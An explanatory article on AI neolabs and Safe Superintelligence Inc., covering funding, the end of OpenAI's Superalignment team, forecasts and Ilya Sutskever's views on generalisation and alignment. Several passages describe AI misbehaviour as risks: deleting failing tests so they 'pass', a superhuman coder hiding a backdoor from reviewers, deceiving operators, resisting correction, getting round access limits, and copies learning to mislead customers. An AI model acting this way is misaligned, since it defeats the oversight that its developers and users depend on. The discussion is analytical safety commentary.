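# Safe superintelligence as the stated mission of new AI research labs in 2026

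## What neolabs are and what a safe superintelligence would be

A neolab is an independent AI research company founded by well-known researchers, usually with heavy funding before it has a product. Most neolabs date from 2024 or later. Many of their founders came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, older companies that set out to build AI at least as capable as people. Some neolabs say they aim to build superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks, and a few of those say they aim to build "safe" superintelligence.

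On 22 October 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard published *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, which described safe superintelligence as a theme becoming central to the objectives of "some of these labs". The article later makes a broader claim, that the labs have different objectives but all share a drive to build more capable systems while keeping them safe and aligned with human intentions.

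The evidence for the larger claim is thin. Business Standard discussed the aims of two companies, and only one fits the claim. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" on its website. The newspaper noted that Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, has a different objective, AI that extends human will and judgement.

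Other descriptions of the same companies leave safety out. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, wrote that neolabs have superintelligence as their stated mission, without the word "safe". Even that is too broad, since Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported on a neolab that raised $1 billion for an efficiency goal, training AI with less data and less computing power. The investment firm Radical Ventures sorts neolabs by technique into six groups, including world models (learned models that predict how a situation will change), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which rewarded actions become more likely), continual learning (learning that goes on after release) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same). None of the groups is about safety, and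 SSI is not among the examples in any of them. A lab can pursue a technique and care about safety too, so this does not refute Business Standard, but the claim needs checking against what each company has published about itself.

### How many there are, and who pays

Reporters were using the word "neolab" by November 2025, when Palazzolo, in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, applied it to research-focused labs that hoped to outflank OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal defined neolabs as startups that put long-term research first, according to a summary in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (McIntyre, 2026). Radical Ventures adds that the founders are typically scientists and engineers from leading companies or universities. These definitions cover how the companies work and who founds them, but not what they are trying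 to make, so counts of neolabs differ a good deal.

The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total, according to Business Standard. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations.

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. Radical invests in this market and benefits if it looks large. It lists World Labs and Inherent, two of the neolabs it discusses, among its own holdings, and closes by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. The period is also unclear, because the three years seem to start in June 2024 and so have not yet ended. *The Rise of NeoLabs*, by two of the firm's partners, Kotite and Rosenberg, gives the period only as "since 2024".

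A total for neolab funding probably depends more on when the count ends than on when it starts. Radical Ventures compares neolab funding with the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised before ChatGPT came out, and puts the latest two quarters alone at nearly five times that sum, or about $26 billion. A count that ended six months earlier would have left out well over half of the money.

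The definition of a neolab matters at least as much. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, counted 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). That total includes robotics and AI-for-science companies as well as those that train general-purpose models. Radical Ventures gives a separate figure of $15 billion for neolabs that pursue general intelligence. If that figure covers the same period as Radical's $40 billion total, more than half of the total went to companies with narrower aims. The $15 billion figure is more useful here because a company that trains warehouse robots is not trying to build a superintelligence.

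Investors value a company with no revenue by its founder and the people willing to join, according to Leonis Capital's analysis, as relayed by 新浪科技. The analysis adds that strong demand in one funding round becomes a reason for a higher price in the next. Leonis compares this with biotechnology, where investors also pay for years of research before any sales. But a drug company goes through a fixed series of clinical trials and then a regulator's review, and investors can revalue it at each stage. Neolabs have no such stages, and outsiders see only scattered signs of progress.

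The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar point about AI startups with huge valuations and little to sell. Each argues in some form that current methods will not be enough, and Etzioni concluded in *The virgin unicorns*: "The thesis is the product. The product is a promise." When a lab has nothing on sale, its mission is a large part of what investors and recruits have to go on, so founders have commercial reasons to choose an attractive one. This doesn't mean that any particular founder is insincere, but the words "safe superintelligence" on a website are weak evidence until a technical plan, published research or a binding commitment supports them.

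### Superintelligence and the problem of checking it

A superintelligence must outperform people across a broad range of tasks. A chess program that beats every living player doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The definition doesn't specify how far the system must exceed human ability, or whether it must act in the world or could just answer questions.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and actions match what people intend or value. Business Standard's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Raises Concerns Over Superalignment* (2026) contrasted this with following an instruction to the letter. For example, if a programmer tells a system to make all the failing tests in a piece of software pass and it deletes the tests, it has followed the instruction literally but defeated its purpose.

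Here the programmer would notice. Much of current alignment depends on somebody noticing. People judge a model's answers, or write the standards another program uses to judge them, and training then makes the approved kind of answer more likely. The method works as far as the judge can tell good work from bad.

Researchers at OpenAI gave an example in 2023 of where training that relies on human review stops working. A system far more capable than its supervisors writes a million lines of very complicated code. A reviewer can run the program and see that it does its job, but nobody can read and understand all of the code in a reasonable time, so the reviewer cannot tell whether it also contains a backdoor. The reviewer could ask the system, but could not check its answers either. If the reviewer approves code that contains a backdoor, training rewards whatever produced it. Over many rounds,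 this training favours work that looks right to the reviewer, and the more capable the system is, the further that work can be from actually being right.

Supervision might still keep up, because checking a piece of work is often much easier than doing it, and machines can do some of the checking. A proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical proof that no person could follow, no matter how clever its author was. But this method requires somebody to state exactly what counts as correct, which mathematicians can do for a theorem but nobody has managed for a claim like "this business plan will not harm the customers". Other AI systems can help to grade such work, but people then have to decide whether to trust the graders. Whether supervision can keep up therefore depends on how much of the important work can be checked against an exact standard, which is an open question.

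People inside the large companies do not claim to have answered the question. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed, adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Business Standard reported. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate is a personal judgement and hard to test. His remark about the plan carries more weight because he works at Anthropic and had no obvious reason to make it look less prepared than it is.

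### Four things "safe" can mean

A safe superintelligence is, at a minimum, one that does not endanger people. Labs that use the phrase can disagree about what would make a system safe, and their statements contain four different answers.

Some people take safe superintelligence to mean a system with good values, one that would care about what happens to people and behave well with nobody watching. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's approach is similar, at least in that he looks for safety in what a system wants. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out how he thinks the high-stakes version of the alignment problem gets solved at a technical level. Good values are attractive because they would still hold once people could no longer supervise the system. But the builders have to get them right, because a very capable system with slightly wrong values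 might resist later correction.

Others use "safe" to mean obedient. The system does what the people in charge of it intend, and lets them correct it or switch it off. Standard definitions of alignment tend to combine obedience with good values. Business Standard, for example, listed human "goals, values and intentions" together. But the two conflict when an owner orders something harmful, which an obedient system would do and a system with good values would refuse. Obedience keeps people in control, but the outcome then depends on who those people are.

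A superintelligence could also be safe because it is limited in what it can do. Its builders might limit its intelligence or deny it access to networks, money or machinery. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that AI labs agree on how smart superintelligence may become. Limits work without anyone needing to know the system's goals, but they make it less useful. A limit set by agreement also binds only the companies that agree, and a sufficiently able system might find a way around restrictions on its access.

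Finally, "safe" may describe the way people introduce the system. They build and release it in steps, learning from the mistakes of each weaker version before making a stronger one. Altman and Brockman's proposal includes this element, since Constantin reported that it would require safeguards before each step up. Gradual introduction gives governments and the public time to adapt. However, it depends on steps small enough for the lessons of one to apply to the next, and it leaves the nature of the final system largely unspecified.

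A lab can want several of these at once, but they can conflict. If a system's owners can always overrule it, they can stop it from acting on its good values even when they are wrong. A company that plans to release nothing until the end gives up most of the benefits of gradual introduction.

Whichever meaning a lab chooses, it still has to show that its system qualifies. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit, takes cryptography as its model. It wants researchers to specify safety properties exactly and in advance, then design mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before anyone uses the system. RESI argues that testing finds failures but cannot establish that an important class of failure is absent. That seems right, and it is a demanding standard. It best suits limits on what a system can do, such as "this program cannot send data outside the building",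 which engineers know how to make precise. It suits good values least, because nobody yet has a definition of them that a proof could use.

### A team at OpenAI

Before safe superintelligence became a company's mission, it was the task of an OpenAI team called Superalignment. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then run it on a very large scale. The example of the million lines of code comes from this team.

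The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to products. His account gives only one side of a dispute that he lost. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had crossed a danger threshold. Bilge (2026) relayed the story in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence.

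Leike moved to Anthropic, another large company with products to sell. Sutskever instead announced a new company in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, that would have no products to compete with its research.

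## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: its mission, funding and lack of releases

Sutskever announced SSI on 19 June 2024 with two co-founders: Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor and engineer who had worked on AI at Apple. The company has since raised about $8 billion. It has not released a model, product or research paper, so outsiders know it mainly from a short founding statement, its deals with investors and a few interviews.

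### What the founders promised

The founding statement on Safe Superintelligence's website is a little over 200 words long, and the last third is a recruitment notice. It isn't a legal charter, so the founders can change it when they like, and nobody outside the company has an obvious way to hold them to it.

SSI's central promise is "one goal and one product". Its founders described it as a "straight-shot" lab that goes directly to superintelligence without selling weaker systems on the way. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else up until then", according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* That rules out a rival to ChatGPT, but it may still allow a research paper, a demonstration or a private trial of a model, since none of those is a product.

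The founders did not define "safe" either. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant it in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", the name internet companies give to content moderation. He seems to have had catastrophes in mind more than offensive answers. GZERO Media objected that a system might avoid catastrophe and still repeat racial bias, make up facts or deceive its users. Deception is the most serious of these, because a system that deceives the people running it would be hard to keep safe in the nuclear sense too. The nuclear comparison describes the kind of harm SSI wants to prevent, but not whether SSI would prevent it by giving the system good values, making it obedient or limiting what it can do.

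In September 2024, three months after SSI was founded, Reuters asked Ilya Sutskever whether the company would release an AI as smart as a human before it had a superintelligence (*Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, 2024). Sutskever left that possibility open, saying it would depend on whether the system was safe and a force for good. He added that it was hard to give a definitive plan and that the decision might not be SSI's alone.

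The founders also planned to make their systems more capable as quickly as they could, on the condition that safety "always remains ahead". Taken literally, this is the strictest commitment in the statement, because SSI would have to slow down if safety fell behind, however close it was to its goal. But there is no common scale for comparing what a system can do with how well its builders can control it. The founders gave no test or threshold and did not say who would judge whether safety was ahead. When Reuters asked how SSI would determine what counts as safe, Sutskever said that this needed a lot of research and that he had no definitive answers yet.

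Sutskever also told Reuters that he had identified a new "mountain" to climb, and that the most important safety work would take place once someone reached the top. This fits badly with the commitment. He may have meant that some safety problems only become visible in a new kind of system, which is plausible, but then capabilities would be ahead of safety for a time and SSI would have to catch up. Outsiders could not easily tell if this happened, because Sutskever said SSI would keep its main research closed, as other AI companies do. He hoped to share some of its safety work, but SSI has not published any so far.

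The promise of no "product cycles" is easier to check, and SSI has kept it. A company that sells a model has to support customers, fix faults and release a better version before its rivals do, and its researchers get drawn into that work. SSI has no customers. But the founders meant this to be temporary. More than two years ago, in September 2024, Gross said SSI wanted investors who understood its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before going to market, according to CTech's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $1B at $5B valuation for safe AI startup*.

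The founders wrote that their business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but they did not describe the model. TIME noted at the launch that it was unclear who would fund the company. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, wrote that the founders had not revealed whether they would cap investors' returns, as OpenAI then did.

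SSI has a regular for-profit structure, CTech reported that September. OpenAI had placed a non-profit board above its business, partly for safety reasons. Sutskever sat on that board, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and changed his mind within days. SSI has not announced a comparable body with the power to overrule its owners. Its insulation from commercial pressure seems to depend on investors who are willing to wait, and the phrase "short-term" leaves open how much pressure they may apply later.

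### The first $3 billion

SSI announced its first funding round on 4 September 2024, when it had ten employees. It raised $1 billion from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel, and from NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. SSI declined to give its valuation, but people close to the deal told reporters it was $5 billion. The investors paid entirely in cash, with no cloud computing credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). Axios warned that $1 billion might not last long without revenue and that SSI could need to raise money often.

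SSI raised another $2 billion seven months later. The investment firm Greenoaks led the round with $500 million, according to a Financial Times story excerpted in OODAloop's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence reportedly valued at $32B*. The new valuation was $32 billion, more than six times the old one, although SSI had released nothing in between. Investors may have seen private results, or they may have become more willing to pay for Sutskever's reputation.

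Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. In the same week, Google's cloud business announced that it would sell SSI access to tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Most AI developers preferred Nvidia's graphics processing units, which had more than 80% of the market, but two sources told Reuters that SSI was mainly using TPUs. So by April 2025 SSI depended for computing power on an investor that was also developing competing models.

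In 2025, Meta tried to buy SSI and to hire Sutskever, and he refused both, according to a CNBC story excerpted in OODAloop's *Meta tried to buy Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup*. *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* cites sources who said that none of Meta's talks with the three companies reached a formal offer, for reasons that included price and strategy, although news outlets often describe Meta's approach to SSI as a bid. Sutskever's refusal is still better evidence of commitment than anything on SSI's website, because a sale would probably have made him a great deal of money, though the amount is unknown.

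Meta then recruited Gross, who was SSI's chief executive and had been responsible for its fundraising and computing power. He left on 29 June 2025. In a message reproduced in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that he was now formally CEO and that Levy was president. He acknowledged the takeover rumours and wrote that SSI wanted to see its work through. He said the company had the computing power and the team, and knew what to do.

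The team has grown slowly for a company with this much money. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts the staff at roughly 50. That is about $160 million raised per employee. Gross said in 2024 that the founders spent hours checking whether each candidate had "good character". Character may matter more at SSI than at a company with outside checks, since so much depends on the judgement of a few people.

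### The Nvidia partnership

On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. NVIDIA (2026) described its equity investment in SSI as "substantial" but gave no figure. Bloomberg reported a value of $5 billion, and a person briefed on the deal gave the same figure to Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*. Two people told Seetharaman that the deal had come together within weeks.

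SSI also gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI computing hardware. In their joint announcement, the companies promised to increase SSI's computing power by "an order of magnitude". In a post quoted by Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, SSI specified a tenfold increase within 12 months. SSI has not disclosed how much computing power it had before, so it is hard to tell how it will compare with larger companies.

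The companies also agreed to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, drawing on SSI's ideas about where AI is heading. This gives SSI's staff a second task, although the founders had promised a team focused on safe superintelligence "and nothing else". The departure from that promise is probably small, since better chips would help SSI's own research.

"We reached the point where our research is worth scaling", SSI wrote in its post about the deal, and Sutskever made the same point in the press release. If they are right, SSI's small team has finished looking for a method and is starting to train much larger systems with it. Sutskever's confidence in July 2025 that SSI had enough computing power is consistent with this, because testing an idea takes far less computing power than building a large model.

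SSI's founding statement commits it to keeping safety ahead of capabilities, and a tenfold increase in computing power should make its systems more capable. The announcement of the scale-up described the research as a direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, but SSI did not publish a safety result or a test, or explain how it had decided that safety was ahead. It may have done this work privately.

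Nvidia looked at SSI's research before it invested. The joint announcement described this as "rare access" to work that SSI guards closely. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the announcement contains no such claim. In it, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past work and said he was excited to see what SSI would discover.

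Nvidia's opinion of SSI would not be independent in any case, because Nvidia is both its investor and its supplier. Semafor's *Nvidia’s frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence* argued that Nvidia was in effect paying for a customer. Much of the $5 billion will return to Nvidia when SSI buys its chips, and if SSI fails, some other company will want to use the computer. The deal also takes business from Google, which Nvidia is trying to hold off as a chip supplier. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips before the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

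The investment is therefore weak evidence about the research. Nvidia presumably would not have invested if its engineers had found nothing of interest. But the deal could benefit Nvidia even if SSI never builds a superintelligence, and Nvidia had no particular reason to examine whether one would be safe.

### How much SSI has raised

Published totals for SSI's funding differ widely. SiliconANGLE reported a total of more than $7 billion. FutureSearch found company profiles that listed $3 billion, $6 billion, $7 billion and $14.1 billion, and it called the last figure fabricated. The three known rounds add up to $8 billion.

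| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion, according to sources | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion, according to sources | $32 billion, according to sources | Greenoaks, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, according to sources | Not disclosed | Nvidia |
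| **Total** | **$8 billion** | | |

The $7 billion figure probably includes only the second and third rounds. Older profiles that give $3 billion were correct until July 2026.

SSI has confirmed only the first of these amounts. The total could be somewhat higher than $8 billion, because some of the money Alphabet and Nvidia invested in 2025 may have been in addition to the $2 billion. Reuters could not find out the terms of their investments. CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* put the sum raised before July 2026 at "more than $3 billion".

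The $32 billion valuation that many reports still use for SSI dates from April 2025. At that valuation, $5 billion would have bought Nvidia about 14% of the company, and a smaller share if the valuation was higher. The size of the stake matters because the founders promised to shield the work from commercial pressure, and a large shareholder that also supplies the computers could exert a lot of that pressure.

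### The rumour of a first model

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. The story spread on 25 August, when Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Casado did not name the model or its maker. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that other people connected it with SSI within hours. The article calls the link plausible because Andreessen Horowitz is an SSI investor and might see its work early. The commentator Andrew Curran added that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but described his information as unverified.

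The next day, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described what the breakthrough might be. A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary models they then stay fixed. If a user gives such a model a long report, the model keeps the text only until the conversation ends. The rumoured SSI model would change its weights while it read, so it would retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

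There was little evidence for this. Globes cited unnamed experts and a post by a Toronto researcher who claimed to have tried an unnamed company's model and wrote that it knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years. A model with fixed weights could give the same impression by searching old documents.

Globes also reported that experts thought the new model should be safer than existing ones. Earlier attempts to let models learn during use had caused them to lose information or safety restraints, and the experts believed SSI had solved this. But the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told Globes that there was no proof the model would be more secure, and that constant learning might change its nature in unexpected ways.

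Eliabayev's worry is the more convincing of the two. When a company tests a model before release, the results apply to the weights it tested. If the weights change with every document, after a month each customer is using a slightly different model that nobody has tested. A developer could keep testing the model during use or restrict what it can learn, but would need to show that either method worked. SSI has not said whether it is building a model that keeps learning during use.

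Baker's and Casado's firms both own part of SSI, according to Globes and 机器之心, so both men stood to gain if expectations rose. Globes also reported, without naming a source, that by some estimates investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If so, SSI faces the kind of pressure its founders said their business model would shield it from.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. did not release a model in August. FutureSearch reported that the company still had not released one by 25 November, and there was no news of a release by 5 December.

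### What forecasters expect

FutureSearch gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing any model, product, paper or public demonstration of research in 2026. The estimate was 38% in August, while the rumour was circulating, and had fallen to 5% by mid-November. *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) bases the November estimate on SSI's 29 months of silence, the lack of posts on its updates page since the Nvidia announcement, and its new computers, which suggested the start of a long period of training. One of the few remaining opportunities was NeurIPS, a large AI research conference in December, where SSI might have presented a paper.

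The longer forecast is less certain. For the first thing SSI shows the public by the end of 2028, FutureSearch gives these probabilities:

| First public release by the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 40% |
| Research publication or demonstration | 30% |
| Model that customers or developers reach online | 24% |
| Product for businesses | 4% |
| Product for consumers | 2% |

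The most likely single outcome is that SSI releases nothing, but some kind of release is still more likely than not. FutureSearch expects a paper or demonstration before a product because it would take few resources to produce and would let SSI show progress without giving anyone access to a model. A paper that described the safety work would also be more useful than a product launch for judging SSI's mission, because people cannot easily learn why a model's makers believe it is safe just by using it.

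These numbers are judgements about a very secretive company, which FutureSearch itself calls hard to forecast. FutureSearch also bases part of its reasoning on an interview in which Sutskever sounded more open to gradual release, which it treats as recent and wrongly dates to July 2026. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) confirms that he gave the interview, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in November 2025. SSI has therefore stayed silent for a year since his position softened, which makes the interview a weaker sign that a release is near. Because SSI has no papers or models to study, the interview remains one of the main sources for what Sutskever is trying to build.

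## What Ilya Sutskever means by a safe superintelligence

On 25 November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever what SSI would do differently from other AI companies. Sutskever answered that he had some promising ideas about how AI systems generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations, and wanted to find out whether the ideas were right. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever names poor generalisation as the most fundamental weakness of current AI models. He also suspects that it is part of why alignment is hard. If he is right, solving this one research problem could let SSI make its systems both more capable and safer.

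### Two students

Sutskever began with the puzzle that models did very well on difficult tests but had far less effect on the economy than their scores suggested. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second, and when the programmer points that out, the model brings back the first. A person with the same test scores would not often alternate between two bugs like this.

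Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, but he also put some of the blame on the people who design the training. In pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, companies use nearly all the text they can get, so they don't have to choose much. For reinforcement learning, people have to choose practice tasks that can be scored. Companies want good test results when they release a model. Sutskever suspects that researchers therefore borrow ideas for practice tasks from the tests, often without meaning to, and that scores then rise faster than usefulness.

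He compared this with two students who take up competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations on them. When Patel asked what the second student has that the first lacks, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor, so the comparison doesn't explain the gap.

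People also learn from much less data than AI models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may account for some of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But our distant ancestors did not write software, and people still learn mathematics and programming reliably from few examples. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could have one too. He adds that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the method harder to reproduce.

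The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputed part of this in a point-by-point response, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He wrote that people take in much richer data than text, so the difference in quantity is smaller than it looks, and that they don't generalise all that well either. But he agreed that current training methods are primitive and waste data, so the two disagree more about the size of the gap than about whether it exists.

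### Value functions and emotions

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces an answer. The training program scores the answer and applies that score to every step, including the bad steps in a successful attempt. The model learns nothing until the attempt is over. One possible improvement is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before the outcome is known.

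Sutskever used chess to show what a value function adds. A player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. If the value function puts the chance of winning at 60% before a move and 30% after it, the drop is a signal to avoid that move in future. Similarly, if a model working on a mathematics problem concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is unpromising, training could immediately make it less likely to choose that approach in similar situations.

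Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function and that people may need them to act effectively. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on puzzles and tests, but he needed hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions.

This is one case, told from memory, and an injury that removed a man's emotions could easily have damaged other abilities. The comparison between emotions and value functions is also loose. Sutskever said emotions still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in because they are simple, though he noted that hunger guides people badly when food is plentiful. Mowshowitz replied that an emotion carries more information than a single number. Fear, for example, may draw someone's attention to a danger they had overlooked, while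 a value function would only indicate that the situation had got worse.

Sutskever said value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He considers generalisation the deeper problem, and when Patel asked how a machine might learn as people do, he declined to explain his ideas.

### A student who has not learned the job yet

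Sutskever's view of superintelligence has also changed. In *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a co-worker and describes superintelligence as far more capable. By 2025 he was describing superintelligence as a system that learns extremely well but may know rather little at first.

He reached this picture by criticising the term AGI. He said that people used to dismiss chess programs as "narrow" because the programs could do nothing else, so researchers started to talk about general AI. Pre-training then reinforced the idea, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once. People came to imagine AGI as a machine that can already do every job. By that standard a human isn't generally intelligent, because any one person lacks most of the knowledge that the world's jobs require and learns what they need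 when they need it.

SSI might therefore produce what Sutskever called "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a very eager student who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggested that superintelligence, on this view, was a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed. Such a system might not count as a superintelligence when released, but it would become one by learning on the job.

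Patel suggested that a company could put copies of the same learner into thousands of different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do with their brains. The combined system might surpass people at almost everything without redesigning itself. Sutskever expected such systems to bring rapid economic growth, but he did not expect one company to end up with everything. He argued that competition leads to specialisation. For example, a company that had spent heavily to make its AI superb at litigation would keep that niche, because rivals would not want to repeat the investment.

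Patel replied that if one company got there first, it could have a copy learn each job before the others started. Sutskever called this a valid argument and said only that his strong intuition was against it. Mowshowitz found the answer frustrating because it gave no reason to expect the outcome Sutskever predicted. His criticism is fair, because an intuition is weak evidence and the risk that one company or system gains overwhelming power depends on whether Patel or Sutskever is right.

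### Keeping a learner safe

Tests before release would not cover what SSI's student learned afterwards, which is also a problem with the rumoured SSI model. Sutskever accepts that introducing the student would involve a period of trial and error. Mistakes would be tolerable if it were learning to build web pages, but much less so if it were learning to run a hospital.

The system could also learn bad habits from its work. A copy in a sales team that misleads customers might learn to do the same. If the developer then combined what all the copies had learned, that habit could spread to copies that had never worked in sales. To prevent this, the developer would have to know both the system's initial values and how new experience could change them.

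This makes Sutskever's favourite comparison, nuclear safety, less apt than it was. Engineers approve a reactor's design, which then stays largely the same, and the reactor does not learn as it operates.

Sutskever hopes that better generalisation would help with alignment. He said alignment is difficult partly because a system's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile, and he asked whether both might be cases of unreliable generalisation. A child who learns not to take other children's toys usually grows into an adult who understands, without a separate lesson, that emptying somebody's bank account is wrong. A machine that generalised equally well might apply what it had learned about right and wrong to each new job.

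The idea is promising, but good generalisation would spread a bad value as efficiently as a good one, so someone would still have to make sure the system had learned the right values first. Sutskever did not claim otherwise, and he said his questions about generalisation and alignment were "still unanswerable".

### Release it gradually so that people see it

SSI's founders had promised a straight shot to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe". He still liked the idea of avoiding what he called the rat race, in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But the research might take a long time, and he had come to see much value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. He added that SSI would release its superintelligence gradually even under the straight-shot plan, so the question was what it would release first.

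Sutskever said his thinking had shifted over the past year because people find future AI so hard to imagine. A young person can discuss being old and frail, but the discussion has little force. He thinks most AI researchers have the same difficulty with very powerful AI, and that reading an essay about it can't compare with watching it work. Once people have seen it, he expects governments and the public to want to act. The Decoder took this to mean that gradual release could start the process of regulation.

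Patel favoured gradual release for a different reason. He said that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He could not think of another engineering field where people had made something safe mainly by thinking about it in advance.

Mowshowitz called Sutskever's approach muddling through, "the plan of not having a plan other than incrementalism". He argued that if people can respond to powerful AI only after they have seen it, they will probably respond too late to control what happens. This objection also applies to Patel's examples. Engineers can investigate a plane crash and fix the design, but a superintelligence's failure might leave nobody able to fix anything. Gradual release therefore needs small steps between systems and early systems weak enough for people to survive their failures. Sutskever did not say how SSI would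 ensure either.

SSI has also not yet shown the public what advanced AI can do, because it has released nothing. People have learned this from companies that sell AI, including those in the rat race Sutskever wanted to avoid.

### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever complained that AI companies had all fixed on one idea, self-improving AI. He thought it would be better to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". Sentient beings can feel, for example, pain or pleasure. They include people and many animals, and Sutskever expects the AI itself to be sentient too.

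Sutskever's main argument depends on his expectation that the AI will be sentient. He said that people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because this is the most efficient way to do it. He thinks empathy grows out of this, including empathy for animals. A sentient AI might likewise understand other sentient beings by comparison with itself, so it could be easier to build an AI that cares about all of them than one that cares only about humans.

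This idea has problems. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI is sentient. Understanding what others feel doesn't guarantee kindness, since good con artists use that understanding to deceive people. And people feel empathy for animals but still keep billions of them in factory farms. Sutskever acknowledged that one might think human empathy for animals isn't strong enough. This is a serious concession, because people would be in the animals' position relative to a superintelligence.

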